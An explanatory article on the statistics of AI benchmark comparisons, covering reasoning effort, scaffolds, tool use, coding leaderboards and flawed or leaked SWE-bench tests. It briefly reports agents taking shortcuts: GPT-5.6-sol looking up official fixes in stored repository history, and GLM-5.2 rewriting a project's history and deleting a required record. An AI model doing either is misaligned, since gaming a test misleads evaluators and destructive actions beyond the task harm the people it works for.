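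o1 has a significant lead of more than 10 points over the August version on Enterprise and over the May version on Chat. It has no significant lead over the May version on Enterprise or the August version on Chat. Someone could therefore promote o1 or play it down while quoting Scale's numbers correctly, by choosing which version to compare it with on Enterprise and on Chat.

The August version is the more natural baseline because it was newer when o1-preview came out. The May version may also have had a small advantage, because it was used to check the answer key and the team looked again at some of its apparent mistakes. But it is best to use all the prompts. Nath and colleagues' combined scores for the two versions are almost identical, at 58.4% for May and 58.7% for August. The apparent reversal between Enterprise and Chat is 1.9 standard errors and could be chance. Weighted by the number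 of prompts, o1's two scores average 66.2%, about 7.5 points ahead of either version. The 95% confidence interval for that lead is roughly 1 to 14 points, which makes it moderate evidence of a real lead, far weaker than the evidence from AIME.

The evidence is weaker still for o1-preview, the model people could use in autumn 2024. Its combined lead over either version of GPT-4o is about 3 points, or 1 standard error, and it scored slightly below the August version on Chat.

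### What results for each prompt would add

All these tests treat the scores as independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would usually be more sensitive, but how much more depends on how often the models disagree.

Take o1 and the May GPT-4o on Enterprise. Their percentages fit 202 and 186 correct answers out of 288, a difference of 16. Suppose o1 alone succeeded on b prompts and GPT-4o alone on c. McNemar's test, one of the methods in the *evalci* library, uses only these two counts:

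z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 16 / √(b + c)

If the models' successes were unrelated, one would succeed where the other failed on about 127 prompts, and z would be 1.4, the same as in the unpaired test. If this happened on only 66 prompts, with o1 succeeding on 41 and GPT-4o on 25, z would be 1.97, just past the 5% threshold of 1.96. The same two totals can therefore give a significant or a nonsignificant result, and Scale's leaderboards show only the totals.

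### Picking a winner from 35 models

The Enterprise leaderboard has 35 entries, which make 595 possible pairs. If all the models were equally good, about 30 of those pairs would still differ "significantly" at the 5% level. A reader who picks a striking gap from the table therefore needs a stricter threshold than someone who chose one pair beforehand.

Holm's method, a common correction for multiple comparisons, ranks the gaps from least to most likely to arise by chance. The probability for the first must be below 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the second below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Only one of the four separate Enterprise and Chat comparisons above remains significant after this correction. It is o1's Enterprise lead over the August GPT-4o, which at 1.0% narrowly passes the first threshold of 1.25%. The Chat lead over the May version, at 2.8%, misses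 the next threshold of 1.67%. Neither lead would be significant after correcting for all 595 pairs. *evalci* shows that much larger tests have this problem too. In a published comparison of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs.

The top score in a long list also tends to be too high, because the winner is often both good and lucky. If the 20 models that share first rank on Enterprise were equally good, with independent errors of about 2.8 points each, the top scorer would on average land about 5 points above its true level. The figure is probably nearer 4, because the errors are partly shared: an easy set of prompts helps every model. o1's score is 6.2 points above the average of the 20, but some of that margin is probably luck and would be expected to shrink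 on new prompts.

### How many prompts a 5-point gap needs

Miller gives a formula for planning a test before running it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the 5% level, the number of prompts required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single prompt. For true scores of 65% and 60%, and without pairing, v = 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 0.47. With d = 0.05, n comes to about 1,470 prompts. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5 and the tester compares them prompt by prompt, about 730 are enough.

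The Enterprise subset has 287 prompts. If two models' scores are compared without pairing their results on each prompt, the chance of detecting a true 5-point gap is only about one in four. The measured gap must reach about 8 points to count as significant, so any comparison that detected a true 5-point gap would overstate it.

Running the existing prompts several times can make smaller gaps detectable without the expense of writing a thousand more. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, the same number as Chat, in which the smallest gap that a paired test could reliably detect fell from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. The example assumes that much of the variation comes from randomness in the answers, so ToolComp could benefit less.

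### Reasoning switched on and off

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, can answer with or without extended thinking, so its two scores isolate the effect of longer reasoning better than a comparison of o1 with GPT-4o. Scale's tables also include three other useful pairs:

| Comparison | Enterprise | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking | 65.27 and 64.93 | 55.32 and 56.25 |
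| o3-mini, high and medium reasoning effort | 65.27 and 64.93 | 63.45 and 62.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 65.27 and 62.50 | 60.91 and 58.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental versions | 63.19 and 60.07 | 57.36 and 53.29 |

Thinking made almost no difference to Claude's scores. The Enterprise gap is about one prompt, and on Chat the model did slightly better without thinking. But the 95% confidence interval for both parts combined is about plus or minus 6 points, so thinking could still moderately help or hurt.

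In the last two pairs, the first model is a reasoning model and the second is a non-reasoning model from the same family. The reasoning model always scores higher, and the gaps are larger than in the earlier pairs, at 2 to 4 points. One would expect this pattern if reasoning training helped more with tool use than extra thinking time did. But none of the gaps exceeds one standard error, so this is only weak evidence.

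### Errors in the printed intervals

Scale lists o3-mini at high reasoning effort as the top scorer on Chat, with 63.45 ± 5.52, but that interval can't be right. With 198 prompts, the half-width should be about 6.7. The Enterprise table has the same 5.52 for this model, so somebody probably copied it from there. Correcting the interval would change the ranking only slightly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite would move up from second, so that 20 models would share first, and the May GPT-4o would stay second.

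The intervals for two of Amazon's models, Nova Lite and Nova Micro, are too wide for the number of prompts on the Enterprise leaderboard and too narrow for the number on Chat. Each score and interval would fit the number of prompts on the other leaderboard, so Scale seems to have swapped the two models' results between leaderboards. Neither model comes near the top, and the swap doesn't affect o1's comparison with GPT-4o.

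### Scale's newer tool-use test

Scale last updated the ToolComp leaderboards in July 2025 and now lists them under "Legacy". Nath and colleagues planned to publish the whole benchmark once a model passed 85%, or by the end of 2026 at the latest.

Scale AI now ranks tool use with MCP-Atlas, which has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools. The extra tasks narrow the confidence intervals to between 2 and 3 points for most models. The leader scores 88.1% and o3-pro, a successor to o1, scores 44.5%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The leading models are still hard to separate, and five of them share first place under Scale's ranking rule.

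Changes in how Scale runs the test can shift a score even when the test has more tasks. In April 2026 the company upgraded the model that grades the answers, added retries after temporary tool failures and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 had led the earlier version with 62.3%, and it scored 69.8% in the new table. A different reasoning setting may account for part of this 7.5-point rise, which is as large as o1's combined lead over GPT-4o on ToolComp.

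## Agents run at several levels of reasoning effort

The on-and-off comparisons on ToolComp were too few and too noisy to show whether extra thinking helps a model that uses tools. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) provides many more comparisons. It tests agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps inside a scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) reported 21,730 agent runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. One of their more surprising results was that higher reasoning effort often did not raise accuracy.

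### Why HAL varies model, scaffold and benchmark separately

If two laboratories test their models in different scaffolds, nobody can tell whether the models or the scaffolds produced a gap in their scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks had ever been run with the same scaffold on four or more of their chosen models, so they built common software that runs different agents on different benchmarks and records the cost of every model call.

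The choice of scaffold can change which model ranks higher. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, GPT-5 scored 42.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 28.3% with a scaffold called SeeAct. With another, Browser-Use, GPT-5 fell to 32.0% and Claude rose to 38.3%. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would not have shown this reversal.

Model rankings also depend on the benchmark. The average rank correlation between pairs of HAL benchmarks was 0.46, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both.

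### The 36 comparisons

Each comparison keeps the scaffold and benchmark fixed and changes only the model's reasoning effort. For o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, the two settings are low and high. For three Claude models they are no reasoning and high. These are the results, counted from the paper's tables:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy rose | No change | Accuracy fell | Cost at lower effort | Cost at higher effort |
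|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 1 | 0 | 2 | $451 | $812 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 3 | 0 | 3 | $972 | $1,114 |
| GAIA (questions that need several tools) | 165 | 1 | 0 | 2 | $1,803 | $1,772 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 4 | 1 | 1 | $3,406 | $3,983 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $863 | $821 |
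| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $44 | $57 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 2 | 1 | 3 | $3,134 | $2,742 |
| τ-bench airline (customer service) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 3 | $243 | $195 |
| USACO (contest programming) | 307 | 2 | 0 | 1 | $336 | $368 |
| All | | 15 | 4 | 17 | about $11,250 | about $11,860 |

The paper reports that higher effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Its abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which is slightly wrong, since accuracy fell in 17 of the 36 (47%). On average, higher effort raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

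The total bill rose by only 5%, and higher effort was actually cheaper in 14 of the comparisons. An agent's scaffold normally sends the whole history of the task back to the model at every step, and the user pays for those tokens each time. If more thought per step leads to fewer steps, it can pay for itself. (HAL's prices ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated text, so the real savings may be smaller.)

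Most of the changes in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a change of 4 points is two tasks. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most combinations, so they could not directly measure how much those scores vary between runs. If we treat the two scores in each pair as independent, three of the 36 differences exceed 1.96 standard errors, and we would expect about two to do so by chance alone. Only o4-mini's gain on USACO, from 30.9% to 58.0%, remains significant after Holm's correction for 36 comparisons.

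Even that result has proved unstable. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website now lists o4-mini at 53.1% and 64.8% on the same benchmark with the same scaffold. The gap has shrunk from 27 points to 12, mostly because the low-effort score rose by 22 points.

The totals also depend on which pairs are counted. The paper's appendix contains 12 more that the main count leaves out, some because the team had not run that combination on every model. Accuracy rose in six of these, stayed the same in three and fell in three. Adding them gives 21 rises, 7 ties and 20 falls. The largest change in any pair is among those left out. On GAIA, with HAL's general-purpose scaffold, Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% without reasoning and 64.8% with it.

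The "high" effort setting also gave the Claude models a fairly small reasoning budget. HAL allowed non-OpenAI models 1,024 reasoning tokens at low effort, 2,048 at medium and 4,096 at high, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. OpenAI doesn't publish the budgets behind its own settings. The Claude results therefore compare no reasoning with a fairly small amount, and provide little evidence about the effects of long reasoning.

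With higher effort, o4-mini gained 4.1 points on average, while the Claude models lost 1.4. But the average change for Claude is about zero if we exclude two comparisons on τ-bench airline, where Claude Opus 4.1 fell by 22 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 12.

### τ-bench airline under two scaffolds

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates customer service. In the airline version, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to change a flight or get a refund. The agent has to hold the conversation, follow the airline's written policy and use tools to look up and change records in a database. There are 50 tasks, each with an answer key.

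HAL originally used a scaffold from τ-bench's own code repository that showed the model some worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, the team found that the examples came from the test itself. It discarded the results, which left only HAL's general-purpose scaffold in the paper. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard has since added a simpler scaffold, which gives the model the airline's tools through ordinary function calling. Matching the costs on the leaderboard with those in the paper shows which score belongs to which scaffold:

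| Model | General-purpose scaffold, lower to higher effort | Tool-calling scaffold, lower to higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% to 32% | 50% to 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% to 44% | 44% to 52% |
| o4-mini | 22% to 18% | 36% to 56% |

Higher effort lowered all three scores with one scaffold, by an average of 12.7 points, and raised all three with the other, by an average of 10. The difference of almost 23 points between these averages is about 2.9 standard errors, so it is probably real, although each score comes from a single run. At high effort, changing only the scaffold raised o4-mini's score from 18% to 56% and cut its cost from $20.57 to $11.36.

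It isn't clear why the general-purpose scaffold did so badly with reasoning. It makes the model write a plan every four steps, which may interfere with the planning the model already does in its chain of thought. Whatever the cause, the largest losses in the 36 comparisons can't be attributed to reasoning effort alone.

An audit in 2025 found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required actions that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that the customer has no right to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would fail such a task, so more careful reasoning could lower its score.

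These faults also affect o1's published results. In OpenAI's table of 17 December 2024, o1 scored 73.5% on τ-bench's retail tasks and 54.2% on its airline tasks. Because there are only 50 airline tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that score is about plus or minus 14 points, even before accounting for the faulty answer keys.

### How longer reasoning could hurt an agent

In a mathematics contest, everything the model needs is in the question. An agent usually has to find things out: what a file contains, or what error a program gives. It can guess the answer in its chain of thought or take an action and see. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, argued that reasoning models guess too often. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback from the environment, and described three forms:

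- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps making plans and hardly carries any of them out.
- In rogue actions, it issues several dependent commands at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In premature disengagement, it stops because it has predicted the outcome, without checking.

The team ran 19 models with the same scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for agents to fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 3,908 records of these attempts from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the fix had worked. As a check, four human experts scored 20 of the records, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. o1's chain of thought is hidden, so its scores are based on its visible actions.

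Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, and the others averaged 2.2. The paper's text describes the first score as nearly three times the second, but it is about 1.6 times. Each extra point of overthinking went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 points lower among the others. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because an agent stuck for some other reason may well start planning in circles or give up early.

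o1's overthinking score was slightly lower at high reasoning effort (2.43) than at low effort (2.77), which counts against the idea that more reasoning means more overthinking. By this measure, o1 neglected feedback more when it had fewer tokens to think with. The paper's text gives the difference in scores as 35%, but the scores in its table differ by 14%. o1 solved 21.0% of the problems for $400 at low effort and 29.1% for $1,400 at high effort.

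The way o1 called its tools affected its results more than its effort setting did. High-effort o1 solved 47.7% of the problems with native function calling, compared with 29.1% when it wrote out its actions as text. Its overthinking score also fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that native function calling explains the whole gain, because it raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate test of function calling.

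A second possible drawback of long reasoning is that it uses up a limited token budget. *PORA* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when an agent should think longer, points out that tokens spent on one step are unavailable for later ones. A long chain of thought that helps when the budget is ample can therefore hurt when it is tight. Cuadron and colleagues add that accumulated reasoning in the context can distort how the model interprets new information.

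A third concern is that shortcuts can make higher effort look better than it is. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models at several effort levels. In one of its benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix software whose stored history can include the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked up that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Removing the history and restricting internet access lowered its success rate at extra-high effort from 77.3% to 59.1%. A benchmark that blocks shortcuts may therefore show a smaller gain from higher effort, or none.

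Extra checking can also backfire. On one task, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the test required.

### Results from 2026

Newer studies mostly find that higher effort helps agents, sometimes greatly. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a tool-use test with 20 episodes of five tasks per setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of episodes at its lowest effort and all of them at its highest. In a harder variant, it went from completing 2 of the 20 episodes to 18, a rise far too large to be chance even in such a small sample. Its token use hardly changed.

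*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a smaller gain on web tasks. Over three repeated experiments, success rose from about 24% with 256 thinking tokens to a peak of about 32% with 8,192, which is twice HAL's highest budget for Claude. Letting the model choose its own budget worked about as well. *Ares* (2026), which trains a small model to choose the effort for each step, found that using low effort at every step severely degraded performance.

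Sun and colleagues also found that higher effort often raised the total number of tasks solved. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight when raised from high to extra-high effort. By McNemar's test, that net loss of three is 3 / √13, or 0.8 standard errors, which is no evidence of a decline. The team ran each task once per setting. In a follow-up on another benchmark with four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

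Higher effort costs more in these newer models when the task is easy. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, partly because the number of model calls nearly doubled. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

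Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check shows the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. Part of the gain comes from allowing two attempts, and the method, like pass@k, needs a reliable way to recognise success.

### Succeeding every time

A user who hands an agent one task gets one run, and an average score doesn't show how much that run depends on luck. Suppose two agents both average 60%. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the second has a 60% chance of solving each task. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and send the others to a person. It couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent, which could fail on any task.

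The measure pass^k separates them. It is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, whereas pass@k needs only one success. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task, then

pass^k = the average of p^k over the tasks

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the tasks

With five attempts, the first agent scores 60% on both measures. The second has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of only 8%.

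In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including o1, five times on each task in GAIA and in the 26 airline tasks without known errors. They measured what they call outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is now the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails counts as 1, so a high score doesn't by itself show that an agent is accurate. One agent in Princeton's airline results is right only 32.1% of the time but has a consistency of 0.69, largely because its failures are so consistent.

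Accuracy and consistency together are more informative. Writing A for accuracy and C for outcome consistency, the average of p² is (C − 1 + 4A) / 4, and with five runs per task

pass^2 = (5 × average of p² − A) / 4

In the airline results, one agent has an accuracy of 65.4% and a consistency of 0.31, which gives a pass^2 (the chance of succeeding twice in a row) of about 44%. Another is less accurate, at 59.2%, but its consistency of 0.65 gives it a pass^2 of about 48%. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on whether the user needs one success or two in a row, though with 26 tasks neither gap is statistically reliable.

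Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low across all the models and that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Their measure of overall reliability also covers how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and tool failures, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable non-reasoning models, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy. Unreliability matters more when nobody can catch a failed run, as with an agent that issues refunds on its own, than when a programmer can review an assistant's code before using it.

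## Coding judged by contests, unit tests and people

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on whether a program or a programmer judges their code, because programmers look for things that test programs ignore. On contest problems graded by a program, OpenAI's o1-mini was rated 910 points above GPT-4o. When programmers compared answers to everyday coding requests, the full o1 scored 49 points below a version of GPT-4o from the month before.

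### Programmers comparing two answers

The everyday requests come from Scale AI's *Coding*, a leaderboard with 1,000 private prompts. Only 20.7% of them are requests for new code. Others involve fixing, modifying or speeding up existing code, and about a third are mainly for explanation, teaching, advice or comments, which a test program can't grade. Scale barred the prompt writers from using public code or questions so that the test wouldn't include material models had seen in training.

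Two models answer the same prompt, and three raters independently compare the answers. They rate each answer on how well it follows the prompt, correctness, efficiency and readability, and run the code where they can. Each rater then gives an overall preference from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 7 (the second is much better).

In autumn 2024 Scale AI reported that o1-mini led with 1,271 points and o1-preview came second with 1,198. If these are Elo-type ratings, as they appear to be, raters would prefer the smaller and cheaper model in about 60% of direct comparisons. Scale retired the leaderboard in March 2025. These are some of the ratings in its final table:

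| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated model | 1,237 ± 31 |
| o3-mini | 1,137 ± 34 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1,132 ± 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 1,111 ± 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,108 ± 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,100 ± 31 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 1,083 ± 30 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1,036 ± 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 985 ± 25 |

o1 has the ninth-highest rating of 28, but the order exaggerates how far behind it was. Under Scale's own ranking rule, which counts only models whose whole interval lies higher, o1 shares second place with seven others, including the November GPT-4o. A direct test is less kind to o1. If the errors are independent, the 49-point gap is 2.2 standard errors, which suggests that raters did prefer the November GPT-4o. By the same test o1 beat the May version by 47 points, or 2.4 standard errors. Neither gap would survive a correction for all 378 pairs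 in the table. The table therefore shows no o1 lead over the GPT-4o of the time, without establishing that o1 was worse.

o1's lower rating (1,083, compared with 1,198 for o1-preview) doesn't show that it is the worse model. A rating depends on the opponents, and these had changed by the time of the final table.

Among the other reasoning models, reasoning training helped with these requests in some cases but not all. DeepSeek-R1 is 115 points above its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, a gap of 5.7 standard errors. Google's Flash Thinking is level with the ordinary Flash model.

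Human raters can reward a clear explanation or a sensible variable name, but they are worse at finding a bug that appears only on unusual inputs. Scale concedes that its raters can't always test code that needs a larger program or an outside service to run.

### Contest problems marked by Codeforces

*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 387 problems from 54 Codeforces contests held between May and November 2024. A bot submitted each program to the Codeforces website, which ran it against hidden tests on the same machines it uses for human entrants. Each model had up to eight tries per problem and lost points for failed tries, as a person would.

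The team then placed the model among the human entrants in each contest. If the model came in place m, its rating r is the solution of

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

where rᵢ is the rating of human entrant i and the sum runs over all the humans. Each term is the chance that one person finishes ahead of the model, so r is roughly the rating at which the expected number of people ahead matches the actual number.

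o1-mini came first with 1,578, better than nearly 90% of human participants. QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model, had 1,261. Then came a long drop to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 710 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT at 668. By the Elo formula, o1-mini would finish ahead of GPT-4o in over 99% of contests.

Quan and colleagues work for Alibaba and ranked their employer's models, but bias towards Alibaba is unlikely to explain why an OpenAI model came first. Their result also fits OpenAI's own simulations on other contests, in which o1 scored 865 points higher than GPT-4o.

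These problems suit a reasoning model because the statement contains everything needed, and the model can try out several algorithms in a long chain of thought before submitting anything. The judge checks speed as well as correctness, and the tests are often written to catch plausible mistakes. But the judge would accept a correct program with meaningless variable names and no comments, which a rater at Scale would probably mark down.

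### Repairing real software

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in Cuadron's overthinking study, is closer to paid programming. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch must then pass hidden tests from the project. Some of these tests fail on the old code, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

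These are the main early scores:

| Model | Score | Who ran it | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 49% | Anthropic | Anthropic's own, with a command line and a file editor |
| o1-preview | 41.3% | OpenAI | Agentless |
| o1 | 40.9% | OpenAI | Agentless |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 38.0% | Princeton | One of Princeton's agent set-ups |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 29.8% | Princeton | One of Princeton's agent set-ups |

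Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, scores above o1 in some *SWE-bench Verified* results and below it in others. Its score in Anthropic's own test is 11 points higher than on Princeton's leaderboard. Anthropic put a lot of work into its two tools. Its file editor, for example, accepted only full file paths because models lost track of relative ones after changing folders. OpenAI used the Agentless scaffold because o1 could not yet run code or edit files through tools, and noted that a better scaffold would probably raise the score. In Cuadron's study, o1 did much better with native function calling.

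The table therefore doesn't show whether o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at repairing software. The comparison with GPT-4o, which o1 led by 11 points, is also partly a comparison of scaffolds. OpenAI's scoring was slightly generous because it averaged five tries per task but left out any that produced no patch, unless all five failed that way.

OpenAI tested o1 and o1-preview with the same scaffold, and their scores differ by the equivalent of two tasks. The large lead that o1 had over o1-preview on Codeforces did not carry over to these repairs.

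Scaffolds still affect the scores of much stronger models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes and reject right ones

A project's tests check one particular fix, so they may not catch every incorrect one. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) calls patches that pass the tests "plausible patches" because they may still be wrong.

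Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, built a system to expose the wrong ones:

1. A language model writes extra tests for parts of the code that the official fix affects but the original tests don't reach.
2. Another step loosens any new test that depends on details of the official fix.
3. A language model writes deliberately faulty patches that still pass the original tests.
4. The system adds tests that reject these faulty patches.

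The team applied the stronger tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The overall fall in scores is much better supported than the new ranking. The new leader scored 65.4%, and its 3.2-point lead over the former leader is about one standard error on 500 tasks if the scores are independent, so the new order is no more certain than the old one.

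These judgements can be disputed. One task asked for a change in how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The original test tried only a text password. The stronger test rejects 25 patches that passed the original but would fail if the password were stored as a number. That is a real weakness in the patches, but the request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

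Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required an unstated detail, such as a function name, `get_annotation`, that appears nowhere in the request. Other tests checked for features that the request never mentioned.

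The faulty share of the whole benchmark is smaller, about 82 of 500 tasks (16%), because OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%.

Weak tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, and these errors may not cancel out or affect every model equally. An agent that happens to choose the same function names as the original programmers gains an advantage that has little to do with skill.

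### Leaked fixes and the benchmark's retirement

A model can also learn in training the names that the tests require but the request does not specify, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the request did not specify. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included a statement that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

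To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three could give details of some tasks or their official fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID. OpenAI tested models from late 2025, so the audit doesn't show how much leaks helped o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year earlier.

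Scores have since climbed higher than the faulty tests should allow. In September 2026 Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, so it failed only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 faulty ones, it passed the other 67. Some of those tests may be hard but not impossible to pass, and a model can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code. But memory probably explains part of the result.

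Few people still treat SWE-bench Verified as a test of the best models. OpenAI has stopped reporting it, and Vals AI has archived it because scores are close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed". In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, which raised scores significantly, so its results from before and after the upgrade aren't comparable.

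OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew its advice. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticizes OpenAI for not publishing the task-by-task verdicts from either audit, so other testers can't remove the bad tasks and recompute the scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish these verdicts, along with a second score on any cleaner subset.

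### What maintainers would accept

Even a perfect set of tests cannot show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

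METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, which shows how much human verdicts vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

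Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, a difference that the tests could not detect.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. The study is good evidence that a 60% benchmark score shouldn't be read as 60% of real problems solved, but it doesn't measure what a model could do with feedback.

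In 2026 the data company Snorkel AI built both kinds of judgement into one benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. Its basic solve rate leaves out taste and design preferences, while its "tasteful" solve rate counts them. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gave these results in July:

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
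| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 is first by one measure and last by the other. This is a cleaner demonstration than any comparison between SEAL Coding and Codeforces, because the models and tasks stay the same. But judgements of taste depend on how the benchmark defines taste. Later that month Snorkel AI (2026) published a revised version in which the gap shrank from 13 points to 5, with tasteful solve rates of 34.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 29.5% for GPT-5.5. These rates are consistent with 33 and 28 successes on 95 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

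### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena bases its Elo ratings on blind votes by members of the public, who write their own prompts. Soon after its release, o1-preview ranked first with a rating of 1,355, compared with 1,324 for the newest GPT-4o in ChatGPT, according to Scale AI. That 31-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes between the two models.

A lead this small is compatible with o1-preview's huge advantage in mathematics because the overall rating averages over whatever visitors ask. Most visitors don't bring contest problems, and both models can answer ordinary questions well. The Arena also publishes separate ratings for categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, which are more useful to someone with a particular task in mind.

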